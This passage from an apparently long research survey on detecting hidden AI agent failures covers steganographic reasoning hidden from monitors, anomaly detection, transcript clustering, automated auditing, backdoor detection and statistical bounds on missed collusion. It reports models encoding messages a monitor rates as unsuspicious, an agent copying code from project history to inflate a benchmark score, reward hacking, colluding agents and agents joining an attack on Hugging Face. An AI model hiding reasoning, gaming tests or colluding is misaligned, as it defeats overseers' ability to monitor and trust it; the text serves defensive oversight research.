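| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 (36% right) |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps to learn. On a second task, gpt-oss-120B did learn hidden reasoning in 1,900 steps, while Qwen failed to learn it in 1,400. Neither result is therefore strong evidence about the model in general.

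Schulz and colleagues also trained Qwen by trial and error, rewarding it for hiding the right values in text that a monitor rated as unsuspicious. It learned to hide messages within about 100 steps. After 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it got 69% of the values right on a task where guessing gets 50%. It got the first value right, but its accuracy was close to chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, which would be hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning.

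The one exception was a packing puzzle whose answer leaves many choices open. When this was the visible task, hidden reasoning appeared under every teaching method. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden answers right after 24 steps, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models that Schulz and colleagues prompted this way failed. A large Qwen model learned hidden reasoning when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer. Agents' ordinary work also contains many arbitrary choices, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors examine them closely.

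To check that the successful models were using their hidden notes, the researchers changed one value and let the model continue. After the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track. If the models had been computing the values internally, the change would have made little difference.

The results are fairly reassuring for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning, at least for problems that take many written steps. They are less reassuring about covert coordination, which may need only a short message such as a time or a target. The strongest models in the study were only prompted, not trained, and the training experiments used mostly smaller models. None of the models had tools. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that do, under a monitor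 that sees their outputs but not their tool use. Such agents may be more capable than these tests suggest.

### Separating the writer from the reader

Most tests of hidden messages count how often the reader recovers the message. When recovery fails, the count doesn't show whether the writer failed to encode the message or the reader failed to find it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) added a program that knows the message and checks whether fixed rules can reconstruct it from the text.

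In 168 of the 7,200 texts collected from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the program could reconstruct a message that the reading model had missed. A test that counted only the messages the reading model recovered would have recorded these as failures, although a better reader might have recovered them.

The program also found 706 texts in which the models had hidden messages in ways nobody had specified, 675 of them by Gemini. Under one set of instructions, Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 texts, while the first version of the program, which looked for the expected form, had found none. Tailor and colleagues added rules for the other forms after studying the texts, which raises the risk of seeing patterns in noise. As a check, they applied the rules to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and got no matches. A text that fails every rule may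 still contain a message in some other form.

A correct answer from the decoder also doesn't prove that the message was hidden without errors. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden message in each. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one four times. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, Gemini returned the new one 48 times. It was evidently reading the texts, but it seems to have corrected single letters to make a more likely word.

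Given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On a mixed set of 72 texts, Haiku recovered 5 messages without instructions for extracting the hidden symbols and 57 with them. GPT-5.4 mini improved less, from 16 to 30, but it recovered all 72 when the researchers gave it the symbols directly. An auditor who used Haiku as a Sentinel without the instructions would have measured a large steganographic gap, even though a page of instructions could have closed most of it.

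## Can a detector find a kind of failure that nobody has described?

An auditor who measures a steganographic gap already suspects a hidden message and has chosen a task that might reveal it. For a failure that nobody has thought of, there is no such task. *Anomaly detection* is an attempt to find it anyway. The evaluator models normal behaviour and flags the cases that are improbable under that model. (DAMEX, the method for multivariate extremes, is a version that looks only at cases with large scores.)

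Suppose a company records how many files its coding agent reads and changes in each run. In ordinary runs, the agent reads an average of 40 files (standard deviation 10) and changes an average of 20 (standard deviation 4). Both counts follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.8 because the agent reads and changes more files in bigger jobs.

In one run, the agent reads 55 files and changes 14. Each count is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and about 13% of ordinary runs are at least that far out. The combination is much rarer. If u and v are the two distances in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation, the squared distance from normal is

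$$D^2=\frac{u^2-2\rho uv+v^2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{2.25+3.6+2.25}{0.36}=22.5.$$

The share of ordinary runs at least this far out is $e^{-D^2/2}$, or about one in 77,000. The company would flag the run without anyone having decided that reading many files and changing few was suspicious. But the agent may have been reviewing code carefully. And a run in which it read 40 files, changed 20 and emailed one to a stranger would look normal, because the company recorded only how many files the agent read and changed.

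### The same cubes, measured three ways

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this difficulty remains even if the evaluator knows the exact distribution of normal behaviour. Many detectors rank cases by *probability density*, which is probability per unit of whatever the evaluator measures. Measuring the same cases differently changes their densities and can change the ranking.

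Take a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 1 metre long, and suppose the edge length x has density 2x, so that large cubes are more common than small ones. If the factory records z = f(x) instead, where f is an increasing function, the density becomes

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

Where f stretches the scale, it spreads the cubes out and lowers their density.

| What the factory records | Density | Cube with a 0.1 m edge | Cube with a 0.9 m edge | Which looks unusual |
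|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length, x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The small one |
| Area of a face, x² | 2x/2x = 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Volume, x³ | 2x/3x² = 2/(3x) | 6.7 | 0.74 | The large one |

Anyone who knows one of these measurements can work out the other two, yet they give three different answers about which cube is odd.

The face area has a flat density because x² is also the share of cubes with edges shorter than x. Replacing each value with the share of cases below it flattens any continuous distribution, and a detector based on density then has nothing to rank. Other choices of f can produce any ranking at all. For a positive score s(x) that never gets arbitrarily close to zero, choose f so that f′(x) = p_X(x)/s(x). The new density is

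$$\frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)/s(x)}=s(x).$$

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, re-describing the data can even swap the densities of a normal case and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Converting the data to a standard bell curve first therefore does not prevent such a swap.

Few people would choose such a contrived f, but data also pass through transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image with a few white pixels on a nearly black background. The white pixels span a much narrower range of colour values than the black ones, so both have the same density. A detector would flag only one dark shade of grey that most viewers would overlook.

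Text consists of separate tokens, so its probabilities don't change under a reversible re-encoding. But they do depend on how the evaluator groups actions. For example, the command that displays a software project's history could count as "looking around", which agents do constantly, or as its own category, which might be rare.

One partial remedy is to compare two distributions, p and q, at the same point. A change of coordinates f divides both densities by the same f′(x), so the ratio p/q stays the same. But the evaluator has to supply q, either by guessing how anomalies are distributed or by choosing a comparison group.

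### What a description can reveal

The choice of description also affects detection in practice. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to language models' activations on safe text, then tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.692 across five models. Replacing its learned description of the activations with that of a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents them with a small number of active features, raised this to 0.806.

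For a structural failure, the description has to include the relation between the parts. In the earlier example of three colluding agents, the votes look independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. A detector that sees all three votes still finds nothing odd in a single round. Honest agents who vote at random produce each of the eight combinations one time in eight, and the colluding agents use only four of them. Honest agents would avoid the other four for ten rounds in a row about once in 1,024 tries, so the anomaly appears only when the evaluator treats a series of rounds as one case.

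### Clustering transcripts

A developer with many transcripts can sort them into groups of similar behaviour and have a person look at the groups. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for this. The tool takes runs from several sources, such as different models on the same benchmark, and splits them into single actions. A language model summarises each action without task details, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a flat map. It then highlights regions where one source's actions are denser than the others'. A person inspects a few examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

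Comparing sources solves part of the problem of units, because stretching the map changes the size of the difference between two densities at a point but not which one is larger.

The tool's best result came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One cluster of actions, especially common in runs of the model MiniMax-M2.5, involved searching the project's saved history. The history still contained the missing code, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost 12 to 13 points.

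Nobody had planted this failure or reported it before, which makes it much better evidence than a staged test. But the kind of failure was familiar, because agents had already exploited the same flaw in another benchmark, SWE-bench. A human reviewer would recognise it quickly, but a judge model might not. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action of this kind from SWE-bench, it labelled the action "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report of the flaw.

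They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed case. In the tool's suggested order, the average was 1 action on Commit0, 4 on a set of deliberately impossible coding tasks and 3 on SWE-bench, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. These counts assume that the reviewer has already picked the right source. On SWE-bench, leaving out the summaries raised the count from 3 to 31, no better than reading at random, which is another sign that the results depend heavily on the description.

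The failures in these tests were also fairly common. In the SWE-bench data, the model looked at the project history in 79 of its 4,006 actions (2%). Rarer patterns may never form a cluster. In a worked example for developers, OpenAI clusters whole runs of a team of agents that process simulated car orders, so a recurring fault in how agents hand work to each other could appear as a pattern. The default minimum cluster size is 24 runs, so if a fault occurred in one run in 10,000, a developer would need about 240,000 runs to expect 24 cases.

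Clusters can also go out of date. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that can efficiently cluster millions of agent steps. Its simplest version assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of behaviour gets an old label. Dar acknowledges that old categories can distort the view of new data, and that the system currently needs modification to handle teams of agents.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), automates a method from the social sciences. AI agents label passages in transcripts, group the labels into categories, and stop when new material adds no categories. On six collections of transcripts, the agents found 73% to 91% of the failure types that human annotators had listed, plus some patterns that the annotators had missed. This comparison can't show how many failures both the agents and the annotators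 missed, and the process could easily stop before a rare failure has appeared in the transcripts.

### AI agents as auditors

Clustering can only find failures that are already in the transcripts, while an automated auditor tries to provoke new ones. In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model calls. The auditor can change its approach as the conversation develops. Its instructions come from the developer and can be broad or name a particular behaviour.

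Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit tools of the trade* how much the result can depend on what else the auditor reads. They ran audits for *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task. Some auditors also received a real software project for inspiration. Others received transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark and the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10, and each average below covers about 20 audits.

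| Auditor | Tested model | Nothing extra | Software project | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Even when the auditors were given nothing extra, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 with one and 4.8 with the other. The software project lowered the scores wherever they had room to fall. The transcripts raised all four scores, but the abstract alone produced most of that increase. The researchers also tried another team's instructions for the same behaviour and offered auditors that team's library of software projects instead of a single project. The library lowered the scores for three of the four pairs, while the transcripts had no effect. In the main experiment, neither the single project nor the transcripts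 consistently changed the results for two other behaviours, sycophancy and following harmful instructions.

There are two plausible explanations for the effect of the software project. It may have made the auditor less inventive, in which case audits that use a real project underestimate what the model would do. Or it may have made the situation more realistic, so the model behaved better, in which case the simpler audits exaggerate the problem. The judges' realism ratings rose in the two pairs where the scores fell, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Either way, an audit score doesn't estimate the failure rate in deployment, because the auditor chooses the inputs.

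The experiment used ordinary models with no planted fault, but the instructions named the behaviour, so it doesn't show whether an auditor can discover an undescribed one. The strong effect of the abstract is discouraging because an unknown failure has no paper to take an abstract from. Rarity is also a problem. Slater and colleagues tried auditing for behaviours such as resisting shutdown, saw very few cases, and left those behaviours out of the main study.

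### Did the model answer for its usual reasons?

Clustering and auditing look for behaviour that seems different from the outside, while *mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for normal-looking outputs that the model produced for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains the idea with a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

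ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states the problem more generally. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let D be a set of trusted inputs. The evaluator first explains why f varies as it does on D. Given a new input x*, the question is how much of

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

the same explanation accounts for. An ordinary input can then be anomalous if the model handles it strangely, and a strange input can be normal. ARC hopes that this could expose a deceptive model, which answers honestly in training because it expects to benefit and lies later for the same purpose. However, the proposal depends on a formal definition of "explanation", and ARC wrote that it didn't yet have an adequate one.

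ARC suggests testing detectors on *backdoored* models, which behave normally until the input contains a hidden trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a practical substitute for an explanation. They change the model's weights slightly, many times, and record how its error changes on trusted examples and on the new case, counting the model's original answer as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanisms for both.

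Suppose four nudges change the error on a trusted example by +2, −1, +1 and −2. A new case whose error changes by +4, −2, +2 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example and looks normal. A case whose error changes by +1, −1, −1 and +1 has a correlation of 0, and the detector would flag it if its correlations with the other trusted examples were also low.

The table gives the AUROC for backdoors that made a small model, Gemma 2 2B, reply with a hateful sentence:

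| Trigger | Best of four detectors based on activations | Nudging the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that shows the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger trained to be hard to see in the activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are excellent results, but the backdoors may suit the method unusually well. Researchers add a backdoor through extra training, and Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour. The deceptive model that ARC describes, however, would use the same knowledge of the world to tell the truth and to lie. The method also needs trusted examples in which both the model's answers and its reasons for them were normal. If a model had been deceptive all along, its honest-looking answers would be the wrong examples to compare against.

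Rare triggers were harder to defend against. Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image models on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When the share of training images with a trigger fell from 5% to 0.1%, the score of the best version that judged images one at a time fell from 0.93 to 0.63. Part of the drop may be because the models had only partly learned the backdoors, which left less for a defence to prevent.

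An earlier paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), planted more varied faults. It trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions that the models answered normally, then had to recognize when the models used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

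The best detector for each arithmetic task had an AUROC of at least 0.97. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging the tone of a text, both close to guessing. No detector worked on every model and task. Detection had usually been easier when each mode used only one name, probably because the detectors were responding to the name, the kind of clue that a planted fault can leave but a natural one wouldn't.

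The evidence is weaker for failures that researchers did not plant. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers 660 runs of agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A detector that measured how far a run's activations were from those of 64 trusted successes had an AUROC of 0.787, with a confidence interval of 0.708 to 0.857. A text-based detector did about as well until the researchers changed the model that played the customer. The text detector's AUROC then fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose slightly. Many of the failed runs may have ended with the agent handing the task to a human, so the activation detector may mostly be detecting that the agent gave up, which is very different from covert coordination.

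### Harmless oddities and harmful habits

Most unusual behaviour is harmless, which can make a detector that models only normal behaviour much less accurate. One of Chen and colleagues' methods had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94 on six models, but the range fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 when they added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test. On three of the models the AUROC was below 0.5, which means that the method usually rated harmful text as more normal than harmless text.

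Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. This small sample was enough to correct the detector for a known harm. But the harmful examples came from the same collections as the test cases, so the result doesn't show that the adjusted detector would recognise a new kind of harm.

The opposite error is treating a harmful pattern as normal because it has become common. The Ticino cartel rigged nearly every road contract, so a model of normal bidding fitted to bids from that period would have flagged the honest bids made after the cartel collapsed. Over 90% of the agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a detector trained on those agents' behavior would have flagged a refusal as the anomaly. Comparing groups doesn't help if they all misbehave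 equally often, because there is no difference to find.

Updating the model of normal behaviour can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose a detector flags the rarest 1% of actions, and a harmful action grows from one in 10,000 to one in 20. If the developer refits the detector to recent transcripts every month, it will stop flagging the harmful action once that action becomes common. Keeping the original model avoids this, but the detector will raise more false alarms as the agents' legitimate work changes. A developer could run both versions and investigate any behaviour that only the older one flags, starting with whatever has grown fastest.

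## How much risk remains when a test finds nothing?

Suppose a developer examines 10,000 runs with the best detector available and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, assuming the detector catches every failure and the runs are independent. Covert coordination is likely to violate both assumptions, and the corrected bound can be hundreds of times higher.

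### When the detector misses failures

A failure enters the count only if it happens and the detector notices it. If the failure probability is p and the detector's sensitivity is s, the chance of both in one run is sp. Putting sp in place of p in the rule of three gives

$$(1-sp)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{ns}.$$

In the card-counting experiment by Rose and colleagues, a judge model that read the transcripts caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. If a judge with that 55% sensitivity flags none of 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.055%. But 20 runs are too few to measure sensitivity well, and the true value could be as low as 32%, which would raise the bound to about 0.1%.

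Other judges did much better or worse on the same 20 runs. None of the four below raised a false alarm on the 20 honest runs.

| Judge | What it received besides the transcript | Collusion caught | Bound from 10,000 clean runs | Bound using the lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Nothing | 1 of 20 | 0.6% | 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | A description of card counting | 3 of 20 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
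| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 of 20 | 0.055% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description and examples of card counting | 20 of 20 | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The perfect judge needed examples of the behaviour it had to detect, and nobody has examples of a kind of collusion they haven't foreseen. The 55% applies to real collusion only if that collusion is about as easy for the judge to detect as card counting.

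A single detector can be much more sensitive to some failures than to others. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer. At one threshold, it caught 61% of the failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% of those in browser tasks, and none in some other kinds of task. It worked best when an agent kept going for a long time without making progress, and it missed failures that ended quickly without anything odd happening. For browser tasks, 10,000 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. Where the sensitivity is zero, 3/(ns) is infinite, so a clean test gives no bound.

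A judge's own output doesn't reveal its sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge in live use, monitoring agents that handle transactions, which noticed only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent data from people. (It also warns that the share of *patterns* a judge notices may differ from the share of individual faulty replies it flags, so the 20% can't go straight into the formula for a rate per reply.)

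Those independent data are hard to get when failures are rare. If one run in 10,000 fails, people who read a random 1,000 runs will usually find no failures to test the judge on. Evaluators therefore have to plant failures, and the bound depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones.

### Ten thousand runs in ten environments

Now suppose that the 10,000 runs took place in ten software environments, with 1,000 runs in each. Whether agents coordinate may depend mainly on the environment, for example on whether it has a shared store where they can leave messages, as in the Hugging Face incident. If coordination shows up either throughout an environment or not at all, the developer has ten independent cases, and the bound is

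$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx26\%.$$

Up to a quarter of such environments could therefore allow coordination, even though all 10,000 runs were clean. The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, which is a little too high because there are so few environments. If the judge tends to miss the same type of coordination every time, 1,000 runs in one environment give it little more chance of detecting that type than one run would. If the judge's sensitivity is 55% per environment, the bound rises to 47%.

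Most tests probably fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent cases that n correlated ones are worth. With m runs in each environment and a correlation ρ between runs in the same environment, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation ρ of only 0.01 makes the 10,000 runs equivalent to about 910 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.33%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The estimate has to come from earlier tests in which failures occurred, or from an argument about how the failure arises.

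Evaluators can make a result look stronger by counting smaller units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluation procedure on 20 components where there was nothing to find and saw no false positives, which put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different conditions gave 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper based its safety conclusion on the more cautious 13.9%, which was still below the 20% it had set in advance as acceptable.

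A developer who can do 10,000 runs should therefore spread them across many environments. Ten runs in each of 1,000 environments would give a bound of about 0.3% even if coordination depended entirely on the environment.

### When the detector flags harmless runs

A very large test rarely produces no flags. Suppose one run in 100,000 fails, and a detector flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, it would flag about 9 of the 10 failures and 1,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 1% of the flags would mark real failures.

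In principle, the developer can subtract the expected false alarms. If a is the false-alarm rate, the share of runs that the detector flags is

$$f=sp+a(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

This correction dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, with s and a estimated from human-labelled examples. In the example, f is 0.1009%, and the formula gives the correct answer, one in 100,000.

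For rare failures, however, the result is extremely sensitive to a. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.10% and it was actually 0.11%, the estimate would be twelve times too high. If it was actually 0.09%, the estimate would be negative. Telling 0.10% from 0.11% with confidence would take about 400,000 runs known to be harmless. Even if the developer knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 32 from one test to the next, far more than the nine real flags. A weak judge adds to the uncertainty because s − a is then small, and dividing by it magnifies every error in f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately.

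The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. To find the margin of error, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, because pairs from the same paper are related, and varied the judge's two error rates each time. This accounts for both the related pairs and the judge's errors, but assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. The method wouldn't help when a test finds nothing, because resampling results that are all zero always gives zero.

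When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people check every flag, since they can read about 1,000 transcripts but not a million. If they confirm nine failures, dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives the correct total of ten.

If the reviewers confirm no failures, the developer can use the formula 3/(ns) again, but s must now also account for real failures the reviewers miss. If they recognise 80% of the real failures they read, the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and a million runs give a bound of about 4 in a million. Reviewers who have just dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well do worse than 80%.

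### How far a clean test should shift the odds

An upper bound doesn't show how much a developer has learned. Kaur measures this by comparing two possible failure rates, one of them half the other. Suppose the candidates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, and the developer considers them equally likely. After 520 clean runs, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520}\approx0.77,$$

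so its probability falls from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were ten times higher, it would fall to about 7%. If they were a hundred times lower, it would hardly move.

Even 100,000 independent runs with no detected failures can halve the odds on the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A more sensitive detector also helps, because the relevant rate is that of detected failures.

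A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can be much more informative than a larger test. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of testers would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean runs in the one-in-1,000 example. A high success rate alone is a poor sign of a good test, because the team may also break acceptable models often. If it broke them 85% of the time, a failed attempt would cut the odds by only a third.

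### The chance that the next failure is new

So far, we have considered only one kind of failure. Now suppose a long test finds 1,000 failures and reviewers sort them into kinds. The developer can fix those kinds, but also wants to know the *missing mass*, the probability that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen.

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the standard estimate while working to break the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

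If we set aside one of 1,001 failures at random, its kind is missing from the other 1,000 exactly when it is the only failure of that kind in the whole set. Such failures are called *singletons*, so the chance that the one we set aside is of a new kind equals the share of singletons among the 1,001.

The algebra is short. If kind y makes up a share p_y of all failures, it appears exactly once among n + 1 independent failures with probability (n + 1)p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ. Adding up the kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives

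$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons among } n+1]}{n+1}=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n.$$

Each term on the right is the chance that the next failure is of kind y and that none of the first n was, so the sum is the expected missing mass. *Forking* (2026) notes that this identity is exact on average. In practice, people divide the number of singletons among n failures by n, which makes almost no difference when n is large.

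If 12 of the 1,000 failures are singletons, meaning each is the only one of its kind, the next failure has about a 1.2% chance of being a new kind. Because this estimate is based on only 12 singletons, it could easily be a third too high or too low. To get a rate per run, the developer divides the 12 singletons by the number of runs instead. If the 1,000 failures came from 100,000 runs, about one run in 8,300 would show a new kind of failure.

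### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how the reviewers sort the failures, even when the transcripts are the same. Suppose they re-examine the 12 singletons and decide that eight are variants of kinds already on the list. An agent that deleted a customer's invoices, for instance, might be grouped with agents that deleted other files. If two of the remaining four are also alike, only two singletons are left, and the estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. If the reviewers instead described every failure in full detail, no two would match, and the estimate would be 100%.

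A useful rule is to sort failures by what would prevent them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have stopped it. The missing mass then measures how often users will meet a problem that the developer hasn't prepared for.

When a test has found no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is of little use. Dividing singletons by failures gives 0/0, which is undefined, and dividing them by runs gives zero, whether there were ten runs or ten million. The rule of three still works. Any failure would be of a new kind, so 3/n, where n is the number of runs, also bounds the chance of a new kind appearing in the next run.

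### Stopping when the numbers look good

A developer who recalculates the risk estimate every day and stops testing once it is low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues therefore designed an upper bound that holds however often the developer checks it. Like the betting method for detecting collusion, it measures evidence as winnings from hypothetical bets.

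In the simplest version, the developer bets $1 against the claim that the next run has at least a probability u of showing a new kind of failure. Every run without a new kind multiplies the money by 1 + u, and every run with one multiplies it by u. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. When it does reach $20, the developer can reject the claim. After n runs with nothing new, this happens when

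$$(1+u)^n=20\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is the rule of three again.

One new failure would almost wipe out this bet, even if it happened long ago. To avoid that, the full method divides the dollar among many bets with different stakes and start times. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues obtained bounds that were lower than those from a Good–Turing method they had adjusted for repeated looks, and lower than even those from a Good–Turing method that is valid for only one look. They also extended the method so that an AI judge's labels can replace some of the human ones while the guarantee still holds.

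### Kinds that a test has barely covered

A clean result can also hide thin coverage. If a test includes a certain type of task only four times and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound for that type is 53%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure how much of a system's use falls into such thinly covered types:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

P(x) is type x's share of use, N_n(x) is the number of times it appears in the data, and τ is the number of examples the developer considers enough. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass.

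In 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, 95% of admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. Data from wrist sensors used to recognise movements gave the same figure. Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that thin coverage is a general problem. It may be, but the match is weak evidence, because sorting any dataset finely enough pushes the figure towards 100%. When Pal and colleagues divided the 14 activities in a public movement dataset into 44 types and then 78, the blind-spot mass rose each time.

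The reported figures also omit types that never appeared in the data, though the calculation is meant to count them along with thinly covered types. Pal and colleagues present it as a Good–Turing method, but for these results they used each type's share of the data as its probability, which is zero for an unseen type.

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) applies the idea to a company's purchasing records to guide which decisions an AI agent could safely take over. The records cover 1.6 million steps and only 42 different actions, so coverage looks excellent when only the actions are counted. Adding details such as the order's value and whether a person or a system was acting turned the 42 actions into 668 situations. Of all steps, 1.7% belonged to a combination of situation and next action with fewer than 50 examples, and 12.5% to one with fewer than 1,000. An agent team has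 many more possible combinations, since each member's situation can vary separately.

### When one run reveals many new things

Software testers have a way to use Good–Turing before they find any bugs. They count which blocks of code each run reaches, on the reasoning that a program still reaching new code may also reach new bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the logic as a chain:

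$$\text{chance of a new bug}\le\text{chance of anything new}\le\text{expected number of new things}.$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run reaches new code is the number of singletons (blocks of code reached by exactly one run) divided by the number of runs. It can be far too high because runs tend to reach new blocks in groups. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the 100th run enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. All of those singletons came from just three runs, so Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a singleton and get 3/100, or 3%.

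They tested this on eight widely used programs, feeding each one random inputs for 24 hours. Their method's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The test would have stopped after 7.2 minutes with their method and after almost six hours with Good–Turing. Both methods did badly at a much smaller probability. For a program that captures network traffic, the chance fell below one in 100 million after less than two minutes, but their method took more than nine hours to show this.

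Most new code contains no bug, so even the better estimate greatly overstated the risk of a bug. On four programs with known bugs, it was roughly 40 to 350 times too high, while the Good–Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times too high. For a developer deciding whether to release a system, overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but it could also lead to much more testing than necessary.

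The estimates were worse when the testing program learned from earlier runs and concentrated on promising inputs. Lee and Böhme's method then overestimated the chance of finding new code by a factor of about 30 on average, while one older method underestimated it by a factor of more than 2,000. Automated auditors for AI models adapt in a similar way, so counting the new behaviours they find could be equally misleading.

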